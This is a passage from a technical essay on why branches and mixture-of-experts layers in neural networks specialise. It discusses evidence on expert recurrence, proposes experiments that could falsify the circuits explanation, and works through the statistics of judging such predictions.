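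Herbst and colleagues described each expert using the passages where it had the largest effect on the running total. Lasy and colleagues tested such descriptions on a wider range of passages, where an expert was active in 15 per cent of cases. The descriptions scored 0.38 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 for OLMoE, where 1 is perfect and always answering "active" scores 0.26. Descriptions based on autoencoder features scored 0.49 and 0.60 respectively.

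Both accounts could be partly right. An expert may act most strongly on one task but also have many weaker roles, which you would miss if you examined only its strongest effects. The curve detector in InceptionV1 raised a similar problem, because its strongest activations were associated with curves but much of its total output was not.

### Do the same experts return?

In the toy models, the router's starting weights largely determined which features an expert represented cleanly. When Chaudhari and colleagues started each expert with five randomly chosen features, the expert ended up representing only the most important one or few of them. Retraining with another random assignment should therefore give a different division. Competition alone predicts this, and the prediction fits the fact that these features have no connections that could favour one grouping over another.

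The best evidence that experts can divide work in a similar way when training is repeated comes from an image model. In *PRISM*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained the model to imitate three larger "teacher" models: CLIP, which links images with text; DINOv2, which is strong on local detail; and SAM, which outlines objects. Four of its layers had 15 experts each, alongside parts that processed every token. The researchers repeated the training with different seeds and paired experts across runs to get the best overall match. In the early and middle layers, different groups of experts again served different teachers. In the deepest layer, the division was more mixed.

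However, the router received the teacher's identity as an input, so training supplied the division that the experts followed. AlexNet had no such label for colour. There are also about 1.3 trillion ways to pair the 15 experts of one network with those of another, and the best pairing will make any two networks look somewhat alike. Tang and colleagues show the results as heatmaps, without a score or a comparison with shuffled experts. The results show that experts can reliably divide along a boundary given to the router, but not that they would settle on the same boundary without that input.

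In language models, individual routing decisions are unstable. Xin trained small models in which the router selected four of the 16 experts in each layer. Changing one starting weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent led to a different set of experts in 93 per cent of decisions by the end of training, though the altered model predicted text about as well as the original. The first changes occurred almost entirely where two experts had nearly the same score, and the differences then spread.

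This doesn't mean that the experts took on new roles, because a decision counts as different even if three of the four selected experts are the same, and Xin didn't compare what the experts did. The models were also trained on only 20 million tokens, so their experts may not have settled into stable roles. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* cites work by Tran and colleagues, who trained models of the same design separately and then reordered their parts to match. The reordered models lay in the same low-error region, meaning that mixtures of their weights also worked well. That suggests the models were organised similarly, although it doesn't show which features each expert contained.

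Experts can specialise to different degrees in models of different designs, even for a distinction as simple as language. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) measured whether experts preferred Hebrew or English tokens. In a Qwen model, 56.2 per cent of experts had a measurable preference, compared with about a quarter in a Nemotron model.

### Which parts of the explanation carry over

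The feedback loop carries over most easily to expert networks. An expert that happens to be slightly better at code receives more code, learns more from it, and becomes a better choice for later code. Routers tend to rarely use most of their experts, which suggests that this loop can be stronger than in AlexNet, where both halves learn from every image.

The idea that features divide between branches where their connections are weak is much harder to apply to experts. In a typical expert, each neuron reads the running total and writes back to it, with no links to other neurons in its layer. Dividing an ordinary layer's neurons among experts therefore removes no weights, however the neurons are grouped. AlexNet's split did remove weights, so there was an advantage during training to keeping strongly connected features together.

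Experts restrict which neurons can work on the same token. A layer should lose least from this restriction if the neurons needed by the same tokens are in one expert, or in experts that the router often selects together. A router that selects four of 32 experts has 35,960 possible combinations, so it has many ways to combine neurons from different experts. There may therefore be little pressure to gather related features in one expert, which would fit the weak grouping that Lasy and colleagues found. They suggest that experts might group tokens that need similar processing, rather than tokens with similar meanings. This would be closer to the circuits explanation, but they leave it to future work.

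Attention heads are an intermediate case. Each has its own matrices for reading and writing, but features can share a head only if they need to move between the same positions. A head that attends to the previous token could carry features that have no topic in common, such as those for grammar, spelling and subject matter, because all three may be useful at the next position.

The least certain point is whether the same specialisations recur in separately trained models. Similar attention patterns form across such models, most clearly in the early layers, but chance matches are also easiest there. For experts, the clearest recurrence followed labels given to the router. None of these studies compared the weights between features with how the features divided, so they don't test the claim that connections determine the division. Residual blocks may fit the original explanation best, since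 a later block can build on features from an earlier one, but the evidence that they specialise is not yet quantitative.

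## What result would show the explanation to be wrong?

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues suggest studying neural networks as a natural scientist would, by making claims that an experiment could refute. By their standard, anyone who claims to understand a circuit should be able to predict how changing its weights will affect the network.

We can test the account of the curve detector circuit with an image of a curve that faces the wrong way for one of the late detectors. The early detector for the right orientation responds weakly, say at 0.2, and the one for the opposite orientation responds at 1. If their weights to the late detector are 1 and −0.5, its input is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, which the ReLU sets to zero. If we then change the weight of −0.5 to zero, the input rises to 0.2, so the late detector should respond weakly to backward curves. If it doesn't respond, something in the account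 is wrong.

Olah and colleagues point out that for circuits this small, such predictions can be checked by mathematical reasoning. But each prediction covers very little of what the network does.

### From one circuit to a whole layer

The circuits explanation of branch specialisation is a claim about how training arranges features, including in networks that nobody has trained yet. Editing a finished network's weights shows what they do, but not why a feature ended up in one branch rather than another. The claim is also loose, because almost any two visual features are related in some way. Once you have seen a branch, it's easy to find a description that fits most of it.

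Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argued that the field relied too much on intuitions from individual examples. They accepted intuition as a starting point, as long as it led to a falsifiable hypothesis. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) lists the requirements for a falsifiable claim about why a model fails: a stable causal unit, predictable effects when someone intervenes on it, and clear criteria for success or failure.

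For branches, a researcher would have to write down three things before training:

- the features, with a rule for assigning each one to a family
- a comparison, such as the agreement that shuffled weights would give
- a threshold below which the prediction has failed

In their work on sparse autoencoders, Peng and colleagues derived three predictions from a theory and, for one of them, used principal components as a comparison. But two of the predictions were only that "many" features would match. A match of 70 per cent looks like a success, but without a stated threshold we can't tell whether 40 per cent would have been a failure.

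### Predicting the division in advance

The most direct test starts with several networks that have no branches. A researcher uses the weights between the first two layers to sort each network's first-layer filters into two groups, and records the groups. The researcher then trains networks of the same design but with two branches, keeping the filters the same size in both so that filter size can't cause the division.

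Filters in separately trained networks don't correspond one to one, so the test needs a rule for matching them. For example, the researcher could assign each filter in the branched network to the group of the most similar filter in the unbranched networks. Some filters will have no good match, and the researcher should decide beforehand how many of these to accept.

The explanation would be in doubt if an unbranched network's weights fell into clear groups but the branches didn't match those groups. It would also be in doubt if the weights contained no clear groups but the branches still divided the same way every time, because something else must then be producing the division. Finding neither clear groups nor a consistent division wouldn't really test the explanation.

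A match between the predicted and actual groups wouldn't be enough to confirm the explanation, because anyone who has read about AlexNet can predict that colour will separate from edges without looking at the weights. A prediction from the weights has to be more accurate than sorting the filters by colour, perhaps by identifying the slightly colourful filters that will end up with the edge detectors.

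Published experiments contain parts of this test. The four-branch network in *Branch Specialization* followed a prediction from weights, but those weights came from a different design. Brokman and Gilboa used identical branches but made no prediction from an unbranched network. *ReGraph* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment that trained two structurally similar pathways on one shared objective. One came to resemble the brain's ventral visual stream, which identifies objects, and the other the dorsal stream, which handles location and movement. Similar pathways can therefore divide in an interpretable way, but the experiment compared them with the visual cortex of mice, not with an unbranched network's weights.

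### Is 48 out of 64 a good result?

Suppose the layer has 64 filters and 48 of them end up in the branch predicted from their weights. If each filter were equally likely to land in either branch, the chance of 48 or more matches would be about 1 in 26,000. The branches have no fixed labels, so 48 mismatches would be an equally good result with the branches swapped, which doubles the chance to about 1 in 13,000. If both the prediction and the network put exactly 32 filters in each branch, it is about 1 in 7,500. In either case the chance is roughly 1 in 10,000, which looks decisive.

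But this treats the filters as independent. If they actually form 16 families of four, and each family always lands together, then 48 matching filters are only 12 matching families. The chance of at least 12 matches out of 16, again allowing for swapped labels, is

2 × (1,820 + 560 + 120 + 16 + 1)/65,536 ≈ 0.08

where the numbers in brackets count the ways to choose 12, 13, 14, 15 and 16 families. A result that seemed to have a chance of 1 in 10,000 now misses the usual 5 per cent threshold. Thirteen families would pass it, with a chance of about 0.02.

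Training ten branched networks would help show whether a division recurs, but it would be a poor test of whether the weights predict that division. If some other cause always produces the same division, all ten networks will agree with the prediction or all ten will disagree, so a lucky match would recur in every network.

A better test would vary the prediction. A researcher could train branched and unbranched networks under five conditions, with different images or tasks, that should give different divisions, then measure how strongly each division separates colour, frequency and orientation. If the unbranched weights carried no information about the branches, the best one-to-one matching would have only a 1 in 5! (1 in 120) chance of pairing all five divisions with their own predictions. This chance doesn't depend on how many independent families the filters form.

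### Changing the colours

Training branched and unbranched networks on the same greyscale photographs would test the explanation. The branches could not divide by colour under any explanation, so the useful evidence is how they divide instead. If the unbranched network clearly separated coarse filters from fine ones, but the branched networks divided in some other way, that would count against the explanation.

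Shuffling the red, green and blue channels separately for each image would be more informative. When Harris and colleagues did this with unbranched networks, most colour opponency disappeared. But colour can still vary separately from brightness after the shuffle. In the earlier example of three equally correlated channels, the shuffle leaves the variances of brightness and colour unchanged.

If separate variation is enough to produce the division, colour should still get its own branch. The circuits explanation predicts that it won't, provided that unbranched networks trained on the shuffled images have few colour features. If a colour branch still formed at full strength, that would be strong evidence against the explanation, because it would contain features that the weights of the unbranched networks don't connect.

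Researchers have shown that such changes affect the first layer, but not how they affect branches. *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features* (2018) trained AlexNet without labels. When the network trained on ordinary colour photographs, most of its first-layer filters captured only colour. When it trained on photographs processed with a Sobel filter, which picks out edges, it learned edge detectors instead.

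The task could matter as much as the images. In *What's color got to do with it?* (2023), face recognition networks did about as well with greyscale photographs as with colour ones. When a network had one first-layer filter, that filter converted the image to greyscale. When it had two or four, one still did this and the others detected things like edges or skin. A branched network trained on colour photographs of faces would be a useful test, because the images vary in colour but the task hardly needs it. If colour filters still filled half the layer, their usefulness to later features would be unlikely to explain why.

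### Removing the feedback

The feedback loop requires each branch to have a later part that depends on its earlier part. Splitting only the first layer and connecting every second-layer neuron to both halves would remove the loop, but if the filters are equal, we already know the result. This split removes no weights, so a filter's position still doesn't matter, and colour filters won't group in either half more than they would by chance.

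This version is still useful as a control. If colour did gather in one half, the researcher should look for a hidden link between neighbouring filters. AlexNet has one, a normalisation step that reduces a neuron's activation when its neighbours respond strongly.

The experiment tests the circuits explanation when the paths use filters of different sizes. On the 5×5 path of mixed3b, the output neurons depend on 32 reduction filters that no other path can use. A researcher could remove the reduction filters from every path, so that all the output neurons take their input directly from the previous layer and no path has earlier filters of its own. If the curve detectors still formed on the 5×5 path, filter size would be enough to explain their location, and the circuits explanation would lose one of its clearest examples.

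Freezing the second layer would test the loop more directly. *Backward Feature Correction* (2020) did something similar with an AlexNet with five convolutional layers in sequence, each also connected directly to the output. For the first 80 epochs, only the first layer learned, while the other four kept their random starting weights. By then the first-layer filters had almost stopped changing, but they improved significantly when all five layers trained together for another 120 epochs.

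Later layers can therefore reshape earlier ones, as the loop requires. If the loop is right, colour and edge features in a split AlexNet should separate only a little while the second layer is frozen, and much more once it is unfrozen. If they separated just as sharply before the second layer had learned anything, the loop would be wrong. The connections might still determine the division, but we would need a different account of how training produces it.

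### Starting in the wrong branch

Another experiment starts with a trained network in which one branch has specialised in colour and the other in edges. The researcher swaps half the colour filters with half the edge filters, then continues training. Training can't move a filter back to its original branch, but it can turn a colour filter into an edge filter, or the reverse.

Such changes do happen. *Approaching the Computational Color Constancy as a Classification Problem through Deep Learning* (2016) took a network trained to recognise objects and retrained it to identify the colour of the light in a scene. New colour filters appeared, and colour edge filters replaced some of the colourless ones. But colour was more useful for the new task. In the exchange experiment the task stays the same, so there is less pressure on the filters to change.

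If the filters stay mixed, the explanation hasn't necessarily failed, because the feedback loop would tend to preserve an established arrangement. The timing of the exchange therefore matters. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* blocked learning in one of two pathways for part of the training. When the block covered the first 150 epochs, the other pathway learned all the features. A block from epoch 750 to 900 had almost no effect, and a block between those periods affected only the features the network hadn't yet learned. The exchange should be done at several stages, including the very beginning, when the filters are still faint.

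Suppose one set of networks starts with its features sorted into branches, another starts with them mixed, and both train until they stop improving. If the mixed networks stay mixed, comparing the two sets' errors would make that result easier to interpret. If the mixed networks make more errors, they are stuck in a worse arrangement, which is consistent with the explanation. If they do just as well, keeping strongly connected features together has no advantage, and there is no longer a reason to expect features to divide between branches.

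That second outcome is quite possible. Jarvis and colleagues trained networks that compress an image into a few numbers and then reconstruct it, varying the scale of the starting weights. With larger starting weights, each number was more likely to mix several properties of the image, but the reconstructions were about equally accurate. Starting weights can evidently change how a network organises its features without making it noticeably less accurate.

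The size of the training steps could also make the result misleading. In Kim and Lee's theory, two pathways with three weight matrices each begin to share a feature once the steps exceed a certain size, and can share it evenly once the steps are only 26 per cent larger than that. If features spread across branches at one step size, the researcher should try smaller steps before concluding that the explanation is wrong.

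The rival explanations predict different results for these experiments. The entry for competition in single-layer paths is based on Shi and colleagues' finding that shallow pathways share features.

| Experiment | Filter size alone | Competition alone | Image statistics alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal filters, with a prediction from unbranched weights | No consistent division | A division that varies between runs | Colour separates from brightness, even if the weights group the filters differently |
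| Colour channels shuffled for each image | No consistent division if the filters are equal | A division that varies between runs | Colour still separates from brightness |
| Single-layer paths with different filter sizes | Curves still gather on the 5×5 path | Features shared between paths | No grouping by path |
| Colour and edge filters start mixed | Filters stay mixed if they are the same size | Established filters stay where they started | Filters sort by colour again |

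### Was the branch too large?

A failed prediction doesn't always refute an explanation, because the test may have been poor, but someone could use that excuse to dismiss any failure.

*Branch Specialization* suggests that specialisation is easiest to see in small branches, which could be used to excuse a failed prediction. A large branch might look mixed because it specialises in something too broad to notice. This is reasonable if someone is browsing neurons, but counting how many of a family's features fall in each branch doesn't depend on what a person notices. If features were placed at random in two equal branches, a family of five would have a 1 in 16 chance of landing entirely in one of them, and a family of eight would have a 1 in 128 chance. A researcher can therefore work out in advance whether a family is large enough for the count to be informative. AlexNet's branches each contained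 half the layer and still specialised clearly, so size is a weak excuse for a failure in a similar network. The excuse is invalid if "too large" just means any branch in which the prediction failed.

### Did superposition hide the structure?

A layer's neurons might look unsorted even though its features are sorted, and Gorton has shown that researchers can check this. The results from the autoencoder for the whole of mixed3b could have contradicted the count of curve neurons, but they matched it. Gorton also suggests that superposition hid some specialisation in mixed5b. That is a good reason to look for it, but it isn't evidence until someone identifies the features.

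To keep the test fair, the researcher would choose the autoencoder's size and sparsity before measuring how its features are distributed across the branches. Otherwise, they could keep training autoencoders until one happened to support the explanation, and attribute any failure to superposition.

### Were the features rotated?

The groups in an unbranched network might consist of directions, so a search through its neurons could miss them. The trouble is that, with complete freedom to choose the directions, you will always find separate circuits. A singular value decomposition writes any weight matrix as

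W = U S Vᵀ

where U and V rotate the two layers (possibly with a reflection) and S is zero everywhere except on its diagonal. In the rotated coordinates, the weights are

Uᵀ W V = S

so each direction in the first layer connects to at most one direction in the second. This works even if W is a table of random numbers. The claim that some rotation reveals separate circuits is therefore true of every network and predicts nothing.

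The excuse can be tested only if something restricts the rotation. A researcher could choose the directions from the activations alone before looking at the weights, or develop a procedure for choosing them on one set of networks and test it on another. The rotation should also leave the network's computation unchanged when the ReLU is included, which rules out most rotations.

### Were the families wrong?

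Perhaps the features did divide by their connections, but the researcher put them in the wrong families. This is quite likely in later layers, where nobody has a complete list of features. For example, Bozoukov gives most of the later 5×5 branches an animal label that covers poses, body parts and breeds of dog, so almost any branch in those layers would fit it.

Changing which features count as a family can make a layer look specialised when it isn't. Suppose a layer has 20 colour features, ten in each half. If a researcher reclassifies eight of the features in the second half as texture features, ten of the remaining 12 colour features are in the first half. A split at least that uneven has only about a 1 in 26 chance of arising at random, so it would look like evidence of specialisation even though the original 20 features were evenly divided.

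A researcher can legitimately define new families of features if they do so without knowing the branches, for example from the features' connections in unbranched networks, and then test the families on newly trained networks. If the families are based on the same branches they are supposed to explain, the prediction can't fail.

Using several excuses makes the problem worse. If a prediction has a 5 per cent chance of succeeding by luck, and each of the four excuses allows another independent attempt with the same chance, at least one of the five attempts will succeed 23 per cent of the time. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points to psychology and the social sciences, where researchers responded to similar problems by registering predictions in advance and correcting for multiple comparisons. The simplest correction for five attempts would require each one to meet a 1 per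 cent threshold.

### Does the method agree with itself?

A prediction sometimes fails because of the tools used to test it. Gorton found that converting InceptionV1 from one programming library to another introduced small differences in a normalisation step, which significantly changed the model's behaviour. If a prediction about branches had failed in that version, the conversion might have been the cause.

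Methods for finding circuits are also sensitive to the examples they use. A researcher typically collects images of one thing, such as crocodiles, and looks for the neurons that matter for recognising it. Replacing a few images with equally good ones can change which neurons are found. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) therefore run the search many times on random subsets of the examples and keep only the neurons that are selected consistently. For crocodiles, this kept neurons that respond to teeth and dropped one that responds to birds.

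In the standard setting for image networks, each example has a 60 per cent chance of being left out of a given search, and a neuron must appear in more than 95 per cent of the searches to be certified. This guarantees, with 99.9 per cent confidence, that adding, removing or replacing any one example won't change which neurons are certified. The certified circuits also worked better than those found by the ordinary method. In ResNet-101, an image classifier, the best ones used 34 per cent of the network's neurons and recognised their class 95 per cent of the time with the rest set to zero. The best circuits from the ordinary method used 70 per cent of the neurons and were right 83 per cent of the time.

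The guarantee applies to changes in the examples, not to retraining. A certified circuit could be completely stable in one network and absent from another, so this method can't establish that a circuit recurs across networks. It can help show whether a prediction failed because the networks differed or because the search result was unreliable.

The same concern applies to the threshold for the 64 filters. Suppose two runs of a grouping method on the same unbranched network agree on only 48 of them. If the runs make independent errors at the same rate, each groups about 55 filters correctly, or 85 per cent. A prediction from one run would then match the branches for only about 55 filters on average, even if the branches followed the true groups perfectly. A threshold of 60 would therefore usually reject a correct explanation.
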